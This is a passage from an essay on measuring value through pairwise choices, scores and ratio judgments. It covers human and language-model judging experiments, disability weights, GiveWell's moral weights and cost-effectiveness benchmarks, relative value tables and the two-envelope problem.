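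To compare the two groups, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into choices. If someone estimated 900 miles for one pair of cities and 700 for the next, they counted that as choosing the first pair. They counted a tie as half an error, the average for a random guess. Two of the tasks, rating product taglines and rating how relevant images were to a search query, had no right answers, so the error for those tasks is the share of answers that disagreed with each other. In a 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues gave different error rates for most of the same tasks, so the table includes both sets.

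| Task | Choices (2014) | Scores (2014) | Choices (2015) | Scores (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
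| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

Choices had the lower error in all seven tasks in the 2014 figures, with the widest gap for city distances. In the 2015 figures, the gap for city distances is only 3 percentage points, and scores did slightly better on taglines. Choices have a clear lead in both papers for circles and piano notes. Choices were also faster, with the median person taking 98 seconds to compare the circles and 181 to score them, and 31 seconds to compare the ages and 70 to estimate them.

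### Why scores can be worse

One might argue that choices can never be more accurate than scores, because scores seem to contain all the information that choices do. If we know someone's score for each item, we can work out which item in any pair she scored higher, but we can't work out her scores from her choices. And processing data can't add information to it, by a theorem in information theory called the data processing inequality.

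The theorem would imply this only if people made their choices by scoring both items and comparing the scores. Someone judging which of two circles is bigger can just look at them, without estimating what percentage of the surrounding box each one fills. Her choice is then new data with its own errors. Scores can also drift. If a rater becomes stricter halfway through a list of taglines, the later ones will get lower scores than they deserve, but when she compares two taglines, she judges both at the same moment.

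Another problem with scores is that people use the same scale differently. Some are harsher than others, but that didn't affect these experiments because Shah and colleagues only compared each score with the same person's next score. When many people each score a few items, as grant reviewers do, choices may have a bigger advantage than the table suggests.

### How low does the noise have to be?

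Even if comparisons are more reliable than scores, they can be less useful, because a comparison has only two possible answers, while a score from 0 to 100 has many. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately researchers could estimate the values of d items from either n comparisons or n scores.

They assume that a score is the item's true value plus random noise from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ(s). If people score every item equally often, each item gets n ÷ d scores, and the expected squared error of their average is

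σ(s)² × d ÷ n.

For choices, they use Thurstone's model, with a standard deviation of σ(c) for the noise in comparing two items. If people compare every pair equally often, the best method of estimation has an expected squared error per item of at most

(5 ÷ κ²) × σ(c)² × d ÷ n,

where κ is the chance that the best item beats the worst one multiplied by the chance that it loses. Since d ÷ n appears in both formulas, the number of items and the number of answers don't affect which method is better. That depends only on the noise and on how far apart the items are. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few items with known values, and using choices if their noise is low enough.

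Their formula is too loose to show exactly how low the noise in choices must be for choices to give smaller errors than scores. Since κ can't exceed a quarter, 5 ÷ κ² is at least 80, so the formula can guarantee smaller errors from choices only when their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. In practice, choices can give smaller errors with much more noise than that. Shah and colleagues picked five people from each group at random, estimated the items' values from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. The average squared error for city distances was 0.17 with choices and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51, and for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy, it was 0.36 and 0.35. Choices gave a more accurate order in all three tasks.

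Before measuring these errors, though, Shah and colleagues rescaled every set of estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. This gave the choices a scale they don't have on their own, and it hid any mistakes the scorers made about the overall range. The results therefore don't show whether either method would reveal that one distance is ten times another.

### The case for asking "how much"

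Choices become less informative as items get further apart. If the best and worst items differ by twice the noise, 5 ÷ κ² is about 10,000, and at four times the noise it is about 5 billion. These are only upper limits on the error, but once the better item wins nearly every time, another win does add almost no information about the size of the gap.

Now suppose people also say how big the gap is, with the same amount of noise. Shah and colleagues call this the paired linear model. A standard calculation for large samples gives how many choices researchers would need to estimate a gap as precisely as with one graded answer.

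| True gap ÷ noise | How often the better item wins | Choices needed to match one graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 69 |
| 4 | 99.997% | about 1,800 |

When people give graded answers and compare every pair equally often, the expected error is proportional to σ² × d ÷ n and doesn't depend on κ. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues prove that this error, unlike the error for choices, stays finite however far apart the items are.

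The paired linear model describes difference judgments, but taking logarithms extends it to ratio judgments and turns it into the regression that Moss uses. One researcher in Moss's data was typically off by a factor of about 2.4, so on a logarithmic scale a thousandfold difference in value is about eight times as large as the noise. If the researcher's choices between two items were equally noisy, the researcher would practically always choose the same item from such a pair. The choices could then show that the gap is large, but not whether it is a thousandfold or a millionfold. A single ratio estimate would usually be within a factor of 2.4 of the truth. This is the best theoretical argument for asking how much more valuable one item is, rather than only which is more valuable.

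Graded comparisons have a smaller advantage over scores. Each comparison involves two items, so with n graded answers every item takes part in 2n ÷ d of them, and the expected squared error per item is about σ² × d ÷ 2n. That is half the squared error of scores with the same noise, so a graded comparison can be about 1.41 times as noisy as a score and still be equally useful. If people compared items by scoring both in their heads and subtracting, their answers would be noisier than scores by the same factor. Graded comparisons therefore beat scores, question for question, only if people can compare two items more precisely than they could by subtracting scores.

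All of this assumes that the noise is the same for small and large gaps and that it averages out. Both assumptions may be wrong for multipliers. The experiment with hidden weights showed that multipliers depend on the examples in the instructions, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares.

### Comparing school work

Schools and exam boards have tried choosing between pairs on a large scale. In comparative judgment, teachers look at two essays at a time and say which is better, so they don't need to agree on what a B is. Software then uses the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one to place all the essays on one scale.

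Researchers often report high reliability for this method, but they have argued over what the figures mean. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* explains the usual statistic, scale separation reliability, as the share of variance in the estimated values that is "true" variance. If the estimates have a variance of 4, and error accounts for 1 of that, the reliability is 0.75.

The dispute is about adaptive comparative judgment, in which software saves effort by pairing essays that seem about equally good. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* reports that Bramley simulated the method and concluded in 2015 that adaptive pairing had inflated the published reliability figures.

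This can happen even in the extreme case where all the essays are equally good and the teachers pick winners by tossing coins. After the first round, half the essays have won and half have lost. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the two groups never meet again, so no later result can contradict the first round. The model puts a wide gap between the groups, and the statistic counts that gap as a real difference in quality. With random pairing, some early winners would soon lose to early losers and the gap would close.

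The team behind the adaptive software changed its algorithm in response, and the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgment platform, stopped developing its own adaptive scheme. In one test, non-adaptive pairing had a reliability of 0.72, lower than that of adaptive pairing, but its scale correlated slightly better with outside measures.

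*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma) lists other situations in which the statistic can be too high, such as when judges disagree about what makes work good. This is a serious problem for judgments of value, where such disagreement is normal. Split-halves reliability is easier to trust. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) describes it as the other measure in widespread use. Researchers divide the judges into two groups, build a scale from each group's choices, and see how well the scales correlate. If the groups value different things, the correlation falls.

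Choices and ratings often lead to similar rankings. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared scales built from people's choices between political texts with ratings that experts gave to one text at a time. The rank correlation was 0.77 for how much fear of immigration a text expressed and 0.85 for how negative a campaign advertisement was. These correlations measure agreement between the two methods, so they don't show which was more accurate.

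### Language models as judges

Researchers and companies now often use language models instead of people to grade texts. A model can score thousands of texts and compare them in pairs, which makes it easy to test both methods on the same items. Most of the tests below used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may make fewer errors, so the differences between methods matter more here than the error rates.

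Licht and colleagues had five open models judge the immigration texts, the advertisements, and statements from US Congress hearings, which were assessed for grandstanding. The models either scored each text from 1 to 9 or chose between two texts. Their direct scores bunched at a few values. Llama 3.3 70B, a large model, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

However, a model assigns a probability to every possible score, and researchers can average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If it gives a 60 percent chance to 7, 30 percent to 8 and 10 percent to 5, its plain score is 7 but its average is 7.1. With these averages, scoring did as well as comparing or better. The results below are for the largest Qwen model, which saw five examples first. Licht and colleagues checked the model's answers against values estimated from people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

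| Texts | Rank correlation, pairs | Rank correlation, scores | Typical error, pairs | Typical error, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Scores ranked the texts better in all three cases, but choices came closer to the sizes of the gaps between texts in two of them. Choices may have done better on gaps partly because Licht and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to both the people's choices and the language model's, so both sets of values depend on the same assumption about noise. For pairs where the scores and the people's choices strongly disagreed, four new annotators mostly sided with the scores.

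Pairs were more useful for training. Licht and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 500 human choices about grandstanding, and it reached a rank correlation of 0.67, slightly above the best result from any large model without this training. With all the available choices, it reached 0.78. Training on numerical values took more data.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that whether comparisons or separate scores work better depends on the model. On a test with known preferred answers, GPT-4o picked the right answer 90.5 percent of the time when it compared two answers and 88 percent when it scored them separately. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 79 percent right with separate scores but at most 74 percent with comparisons. Wang and colleagues think only stronger models can make good use of seeing both answers at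 once.

They also found that averaging over the possible scores was more accurate than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that whole-number scores can tie even when the model has information about which answer is better. Llama's most likely scores were tied for 35 percent of the pairs, but the averages still ranked the right answer higher in 69 percent of those ties.

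Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, concludes that small models are better at comparing than at measuring. The paper checks the scores that a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave to 480 answers against those of a stronger model, GPT-5. The correlation was only 0.39, and GPT-4.1 nano gave 61 percent of the answers exactly 0.85 out of 1. Yet when its scores for two answers differed, they put the answers in the same order as GPT-5 73.6 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence for comparisons than it looks, because the order was taken from the scores themselves and pairs with tied scores were left out.

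But Sood worked out the pairs from the small model's scores, so the model never compared anything. The 73.6 percent figure reflects the same moderate agreement as the correlation of 0.39. Two sets of bell-shaped scores with that correlation should order about 63 percent of pairs the same way. Sood's own figure is 64 percent when ties count as half right, and 73.6 percent only when ties are left out.

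### Changing the scale or the order

If changing the scoring scale only changed the units, a model that gives an answer 4 out of 5 should give it 8 out of 10. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* with six models, which could give fractional scores on every scale. They measured how closely the rescaled scores matched across three scales, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.95 when models judged how toxic a text was, but 0.74 when they judged the quality of chatbots' answers, with one small model at 0.48.

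The scale also affected how well the models agreed with people. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items on the same three scales. Agreement between the average student and the average model was 0.85 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.81 from 0 to 10, and 0.84 from 0 to 100. These differences are small, and although agreement was lowest overall on the scale from 0 to 10, that scale had the highest agreement for chatbots' answers.

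Comparisons can also be unreliable, because the order of the two items can change the answer. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, had six models compare famous short poems. GPT-4.1 mini gave inconsistent answers on 39 percent of the pairs when Li swapped the order of the poems.

Li estimates that only 13 percent of the model's individual choices were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with contradictions in 39 percent of pairs. If errors were independent, a 13 percent error rate would produce contradictions in about 23 percent of pairs (2 × 0.13 × 0.87), and reaching 39 percent would take an error rate of about 27 percent. Perhaps the errors are concentrated on poems that the model judged almost equally good, where they have little effect on the overall ranking.

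The usual remedy for order effects is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers. This would also be useful when the answers are ratios, but the analytic hierarchy process has people compare each pair only once and fills in the reciprocal for the reverse order.

Models whose own choices are mostly consistent can still rank the same items differently. When Li ranked 100 advertising slogans by each model's choices, the two most similar rankings had a correlation of only 0.34.

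### Giving careful judges more weight

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, combined the choices of eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. Each model gave a probability that one summary was better. Qian and colleagues tried two ways of counting a probability of 0.9: as nine tenths of a win and as a full win. The second way discards how sure the model was.

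For six of the eight models, discarding the probabilities and keeping only the choices gave a ranking closer to people's. Qian and colleagues think this is because the probabilities were so inconsistent with each other that no single set of values could fit them, while the choices were less affected. When they pooled all eight models, much of the noise cancelled out and the probabilities helped slightly, giving a rank correlation with people's judgments of 0.49, compared with 0.47 for choices alone.

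This is a warning about asking people for more detail than they can give consistently. It isn't direct evidence about multipliers, though, because a model's probability measures its confidence that one summary is better, not its estimate of how much better. The probability can be close to 1 even when the estimated difference is small.

The models sometimes preferred one reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When models judged how engaging six replies in a conversation were, Qian and colleagues found such cycles in 44 percent of the sets of three replies. With one choice per pair, at most 8 of the 20 sets, or 40 percent, can be cycles, so the count presumably includes choices that changed with the order of the replies.

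To give less weight to unreliable judges, Qian and colleagues added a number σ for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((u(B) − u(A)) ÷ σ)).

A judge with a large σ gives probabilities close to a half even when the items are far apart in value. The method estimates every σ and every item's value together, without any human ratings. In the earlier example of a careful panel and a noisy one, this would be like estimating a separate k (1 ÷ σ) for each panel. The estimates show how noisy the panels are relative to each other, but they don't fix the overall scale, because doubling every σ and every u leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

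The gain was small, from a rank correlation of 0.494 to 0.505. The estimates of σ did identify the better judges. Across the eight models, 1 ÷ σ correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a model's choices formed cycles, and at 0.72 with how well its ranking matched people's. But the method favors consistent judges even when they are consistently wrong. Qian and colleagues point out that if most of the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, it may remain in the final ranking.

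### Which results apply to ratios?

The Mechanical Turk workers, teachers and language models in these experiments chose between items, scored them, or gave probabilities, but none of them gave a multiplier. Only the theory of graded comparisons applies to ratio judgments, and only if people tend to be off by about the same factor for large multipliers as for small ones.

The low error rates for choices are therefore weak evidence that ratio questions are reliable. Some of the advantage should carry over, because a person who gives a multiplier also sees both items together. But that person has to come up with a number, which choosing between the items doesn't require.

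City distances would be a good test of how much of the advantage remains, since they have a true zero and known ratios. Researchers could repeat Shah and colleagues' experiment with a third group that estimates how many times as far apart one pair of cities is as another. They could then check the multipliers, the scores and the choices against a map.

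## How do cost-effectiveness comparisons use ratios?

Charities and health agencies have to choose between programs without an objective way to check each program's value. In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, the charity evaluator GiveWell very roughly estimates that a $10,000 donation could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Trials can measure how much each program achieves, but which program is best also depends on how many doublings of consumption a child's life is worth.

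For two programs A and B, the comparison has two parts:

value per dollar of A ÷ value per dollar of B = (outcomes per dollar of A ÷ outcomes per dollar of B) × (value of one A outcome ÷ value of one B outcome).

Researchers can measure the first part. The second part is an exchange rate between unlike outcomes, which is always a ratio judgment. The baseline for both outcomes is what would have happened without the program.

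A rough rate is sometimes enough to rank two programs. The malaria program beats cash if a child's life is worth more than 7.5 doublings (15 ÷ 2), and hardly anyone would value it lower. But the malaria program beats clubfoot treatment only if a life is worth more than 4 corrected cases (8 ÷ 2). GiveWell's weights make the life of a child aged one to four worth about 4.2 cases, so lowering that value slightly, to below 4, would reverse the ranking.

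### How bad is blindness?

Epidemiologists compare illness with death in disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs. A year of life lost to early death counts as one DALY, and a year lived with an illness counts as that illness's disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If blindness has a weight of 0.2, five years of blindness count the same as one year of life lost.

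One way to set a weight is the person trade-off, which asks how many people one program would have to help to be as good as another. Suppose someone thinks that curing 5,000 people of blindness for a year is as good as giving an extra year of life to 1,000 healthy people who would otherwise die. By that judgment, a year of blindness is a fifth as bad as a lost year of life, so its weight is 0.2.

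The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health is lost to each disease, relied partly on person trade-offs for its 1996 weights. Its researchers also asked people to choose between extending the lives of healthy people and extending the lives of people with a given condition. Someone who gives blindness a weight of 0.2 should think that an extra year for 1,000 sighted people is as good as an extra year for 1,250 blind people, because 1,250 × 0.8 is 1,000. Many people would say 1,000 blind people instead, which implies a weight of zero. They may still see blindness as a loss of health but think it unfair to value a blind person's survival less. A multiplier from a person trade-off can therefore mix a judgment about the size of a benefit with a judgment about who deserves it.

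Critics also thought there were too few judges. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that a panel of ten health experts valued all 483 health states in 1996.

For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the general public, mostly using binary comparisons. People read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which person was healthier. The researchers surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, with at least 2,430 in each country. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered on the web. Together they made 379,492 choices about 220 health states.

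A model like Thurstone's turned these choices into a severity score for each state. But the scores were in units of noise, so they didn't show how bad any state was compared with death. To find out, one version of the web survey also had people compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent illness, for 30 of the states. Salomon and colleagues used these answers to fit a line:

ln(w ÷ (1 − w)) = α + β × s,

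where s is a state's severity score and w is its disability weight. The line then gave weights to all the other states. β does the job that k couldn't do in the Bradley-Terry model, because it converts units of noise into units of health.

The result depends heavily on this step. Suppose people's answers to the questions about saving lives give a weight of 0.2 to a state with a score of 0, and 0.5 to a state with a score of 1. Each extra point of severity then multiplies w ÷ (1 − w) by 4, and a milder state with a score of −1 gets a weight of 0.06. If their answers had given the second state 0.33 instead, each point would only double w ÷ (1 − w), and the milder state would get 0.11. That is nearly twice the weight, with the same answers about who is healthier.

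### What the countries agreed on

The severity scores from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the scores from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the combined data included each survey's own answers. A better test is to compare the web survey, whose participants had the most education, with the survey in Tanzania, whose participants had the least, and their scores correlated at 0.89.

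This is good evidence that people in very different places agree about which conditions are worse, but not that they agree on ratios. None of the household surveys included the questions about saving lives, so, as Salomon and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether people in different countries would trade illness against death at the same rate. The researchers also normalised the scores before comparing surveys, which would hide a difference in overall scale.

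The new weights correlated at 0.70 with the ones that the World Health Organization had been using, but some of them changed enormously.

| Condition | Old weight | New weight | Years as bad as one lost year, old | Years as bad as one lost year, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 100 |
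| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 | 17 | 3.7 |

Blindness was four times as bad as untreated epilepsy under the old weights, but is about half as bad under the new ones. A health ministry that can prevent either one for the same price would have to switch from preventing blindness to preventing epilepsy.

Part of the reason may be that the question asked who is "healthier". Someone may regard a blind person as quite healthy while thinking that blindness makes life much harder. Salomon and colleagues chose to measure loss of health instead of loss of wellbeing, partly because they expected people to agree on it more. The short descriptions of the conditions also mattered. The description of profound hearing loss left out anxiety and depression, which may be why the condition's weight was so low. The descriptions of drug problems named drug use as the cause, which may have invited disapproval.

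For the 2013 version of the study, Salomon et al. (2015) added web surveys from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) analysed these surveys in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, and the added respondents brought the total above 60,000. More respondents reduce random error, but they don't show whether one set of weights suits everybody. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) doubted that one set suits poor communities, and derived separate weights from a Cape Town survey in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) point out in *Review of disability weight studies* that the many sets of weights are also hard to compare, because researchers have used different judges, descriptions and questions.

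### What is a life worth in doubled incomes?

DALYs leave out income, so they can't be used to compare malaria drugs with cash transfers. GiveWell makes such comparisons using what it calls moral weights. It sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 and states the value of every other outcome relative to that. GiveWell (2025) describes how the weights have changed.

| Outcome | Early 2019 | After the 2019 survey | 2025 |
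|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averting a child's death | 48 | 100 | 134 (age five) |
| Averting an adult's death | 85 | 100 | 86 (age forty) |

GiveWell once valued an adult's life at 1.8 times a child's, but within a few years it valued a five-year-old's life at 1.6 times a forty-year-old's. Its first set of weights came from its staff, and the second also drew on a survey of people living in poverty. For the third, GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, but didn't ask them to compare deaths with income.

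GiveWell values averting a year of full disability at 2.3 doublings of consumption. For a particular condition, it multiplies this value by a disability weight. These weights are based on people's choices about who is healthier, so those choices affect GiveWell's grants. In one simplified example, correcting a child's clubfoot prevents 50 years of a condition with a weight of 0.237, so it is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 doublings of consumption.

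GiveWell gets the 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death at each age by the years a person of that age has left, and averaging the results for people aged ten and over. The rate between disability and income therefore depends on how GiveWell values averting deaths. If GiveWell values lives twice as highly as it should, it also overvalues averting disability by the same factor, so comparing the two values won't reveal the error.

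*Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* looks back at the research organisation IDinsight's interviews with 1,820 poor people in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Respondents valued averting deaths more highly than earlier extrapolations had suggested. But the survey had a problem, because many respondents were "never-switchers", who chose to save lives however many people would get cash instead.

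IDinsight tried again in 2025 with better comprehension checks, more time to think, and methods meant to reward honest answers, but the answers were no more consistent. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. Nearly everyone refused to trade a young woman's access to family planning for cash.

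Researchers have to decide how to count people who won't name a ratio. Suppose three people value a life at 30, 100 and 300 doublings, and a fourth says that no number is enough. If the researcher drops the fourth person, the median is 100. If the fourth person counts as anything above 300, the median lies between 100 and 300, and the mean has no upper limit. When nearly everyone refuses, the median can't give a usable figure either. Some people who never switched may not have accepted the imaginary scenario, but many explained their answers as a matter of moral principle. Someone who thinks that saving a life always comes first has no multiplier to report, however carefully the researcher asks.

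IDinsight concluded that it's better to ask people how much they would pay for a lower risk of death. If people would each pay $10 to reduce their risk by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people would together pay $100,000 to avert one death on average. Dividing $100,000 by the cost of doubling someone's consumption for a year gives the exchange rate between the two outcomes. People find this question easier to answer, but it measures how they value risks to themselves, which may differ from how they would divide a charity's money.

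### Cash as a benchmark

GiveWell reports a program's cost-effectiveness as a multiple of a benchmark. Until November 2025 it called the unit "cash", because it based the benchmark on the main cash-transfer program of the charity GiveDirectly. A program rated at 10 times cash did 10 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's.

After new research, GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's cash transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. If cash had remained the unit, a program rated at 12 times cash would have dropped to 3 or 4 times, although nobody had learned anything new about that program. GiveWell (2026) instead defines the benchmark by the cost of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, leaving out any effects on health or the wider economy. This kept the benchmark at about 0.003 units of value per dollar, so old and new ratings remain comparable.

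At that rate, a doubling of consumption costs about $330. Since May 2026, GiveWell has required programs to be at least 6 times as good as the benchmark, so each unit of value can cost at most about $56. Saving a child aged one to four counts as 127 units, so a program that does only that would have to avert each death for about $7,000 or less.

The exchange rate between lives and income affects which programs qualify for funding. Suppose a program that only prevents deaths is rated at 8 times the benchmark, and a job-training program that only raises incomes is rated at 5. If GiveWell decided that a life was worth half as many doublings of income, the first program would fall to 4 and the second would stay at 5. GiveWell (2025) says its usual rate of about 100 to 1 has made income programs less likely to get funding, and that some of its staff, some of its donors and some of the people it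 tries to help value income more highly.

A lot of money depends on these ratings. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. One of this year's grants, for contraceptives, has a rating of about 19. GiveWell warns against taking such figures literally and mainly uses them to judge whether a program meets the bar.

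Another option is to measure every outcome in wellbeing. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) does this with wellbeing-adjusted life-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is usually one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Researchers can use people's absolute scores to calculate how many doublings of income a life is worth, so nobody has to state that ratio directly.

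Ratio comparisons still depend on the neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose a child would have lived another 60 years with a life satisfaction of 4.5, and doubling someone's consumption adds 0.5 WELLBYs. If the neutral point is 0, the child's death loses 60 × 4.5 = 270 WELLBYs, as much as 540 doublings would add. If the neutral point is 2, the loss is 150 WELLBYs, or 300 doublings. If it is 4, the loss is only 30 WELLBYs, or 60 doublings. Judging the ratio therefore requires judging where on the scale life stops being worth living, which is at least as hard.

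### Values without a single unit

Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute proposed relative value functions, which let evaluators compare items without first choosing a unit. A relative value function is code that takes any two items and returns the ratio of their values, along with the uncertainty in that ratio. Running it on every pair produces a table that gives each item's value in units of every other item.

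To see the advantage, suppose an evaluator thinks that each of two conferences is worth between 10 and 1,000 units of some kind, with 90 percent confidence. The conferences had similar speakers and similar audiences, so she is also sure that one is worth between 0.5 and 2 times the other. If she writes down only the two ranges, a colleague who treats them as unrelated will calculate that the second conference is worth anywhere from 1/26 of the first to 26 times as much. (This assumes bell curves on a logarithmic scale, as do the other ranges below.)

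If the second conference costs three times as much to run, the colleague will estimate a 29 percent chance that it is worth the extra money. Under the evaluator's ratio, the chance is below 1 percent. Her uncertainty is almost entirely about how much conferences of this kind are worth, which affects both conferences equally.

The code preserves this knowledge by reusing the same random draws. It draws a value for the first conference, say 20, and a ratio, say 1.5, and multiplies them to value the second conference at 30. The next draw might be 600 and 0.8, which makes the second conference worth 480. Dividing the second conference's value by the first's within each draw gives back 1.5 and 0.8. Someone who stored the two lists of values separately could divide values from different draws, such as 480 by 20, and get 24.

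If we add two essays that are also worth 0.5 to 2 times each other, and conference A is worth 10 to 1,000 times as much as essay A, we then have three judgments, which are enough to fill the whole table. Each range is the value of the row item in units of the column item.

| | Conference A | Conference B | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference A | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 10 to 1,000 | 9 to 1,100 |
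| Conference B | 0.5 to 2 | 1 | 9 to 1,100 | 8 to 1,200 |
| Essay A | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0009 to 0.11 | 1 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Essay B | 0.0009 to 0.11 | 0.0008 to 0.12 | 0.5 to 2 | 1 |

Comparisons between similar items stay precise even though comparisons between conferences and essays are very uncertain. One person can value the conferences and another the essays. A third can then connect the two sets with a single ratio, or leave them unconnected until someone is willing to guess.

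### Does the table contain anything new?

Readers of Gooen's proposal objected that the table is redundant. If its numbers are coherent, any column determines all the others, because the ratio of A to B is A's value in essays divided by B's value in essays. If the entries are ranges instead of single numbers, the correlations between the column's entries are also needed. In the table above, the three ranges in the essay A column and the three correlations between them would contain the same information about the uncertainty as the six ranges for the six pairs.

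Gooen agrees that the table is a way of presenting a set of values and their correlations, not a new theory of value, but defends it on practical grounds. People who list values in a single unit almost never record correlations, and find correlations hard to think about when the scale is arbitrary. The evaluator's list would need to include a correlation of about 0.95 between the logarithms of the two conferences' values to capture what she knows about them. Few people could estimate that correlation, but many could say that one conference is worth between half and twice as much as the other.

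This reply seems right about storing uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The code calculates most of the table, so the table would be coherent even if the three original judgments were wrong. To test those judgments, the evaluator would have to compare conference B with essay B directly, without looking at the table. Sempere's 2021 app, which asks people about one pair at a time, allows this kind of check.

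The values in the table also can't simply be added. If two surveys would answer the same question, each may be worth 10 essays on its own, but both together are worth only about 10 essays. Gooen suggests functions that compare whole sets of projects, though these functions would take far more work to write.

A few readers wondered whether each column in the table could have its own context. A person who thinks about $5 may imagine someone very poor, while a person who thinks about $10 million imagines a rich foundation. The value of A in units of B would then not be the reciprocal of the value of B in units of A. The table would contain more information, but nobody could use it to make a decision without first choosing a context.

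### The two-envelope problem

Reciprocals can also fail when every context is the same, if people average over uncertain ratios. Suppose a donor can avert one death (A) or double the consumption of 100 people for a year (B). She thinks it equally likely that a life is worth 1,000 doublings or 10. A is therefore worth either 10 times as much as B or a tenth as much. The expected value of A in units of B is

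0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05,

so averting the death looks about five times as good. But B is worth either a tenth of A or 10 times A, so the expected value of B in units of A is also 5.05, and now giving the money looks about five times as good.

This is a version of the two-envelope problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you pick, the other seems equally likely to contain twice as much or half as much. On average that is 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap, but by the same reasoning you should then swap back.

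The mistake is to average the ratios. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should compare the expected value of A with the expected value of B, and the ratio of two expected values is different from the expected value of a ratio. Writing E for expected value, and using the fact that A = B × (A ÷ B),

E(A) ÷ E(B) = E(B × (A ÷ B)) ÷ E(B).

So the right answer is an average of the possible ratios, each weighted by its probability times B's value in that case. This equals the plain average if B is worth the same in every case. Here are three beliefs that fit the donor's ratios of 10 and 0.1.

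| What stays the same in both cases | A and B if a life is worth 1,000 doublings | A and B if a life is worth 10 doublings | E(A) ÷ E(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of money | 10 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 5.05 |
| The value of a life | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 10 | 0.2 |
| The value of the better option | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 |

The donor should avert the death if she is sure how much money matters and unsure how much a life matters, and give the money if it's the other way round. She can't decide from the ratios alone, because they don't show how much is at stake in each case.

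One solution is to value both options in a common unit that is worth the same in every case. This works well when the donor is unsure about facts. Suppose she cares only about wellbeing. In the first case, averting the death produces 200 WELLBYs and the money produces 20. In the second, averting the death produces 30 and the money produces 300. The ratios are still 10 and 0.1, but the expected values are 115 for averting the death and 160 for the money, so the money is 1.4 times as good.

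Using a common unit works less well when the uncertainty is moral. If a donor doesn't know how much a longer life matters compared with a happier one, she can't assume that a WELLBY is equally important whatever the answer is. She could choose the unit she understands best, perhaps the value of a doubled income to someone she has met. But then she is assuming that its importance is certain, and that assumption can decide the result.

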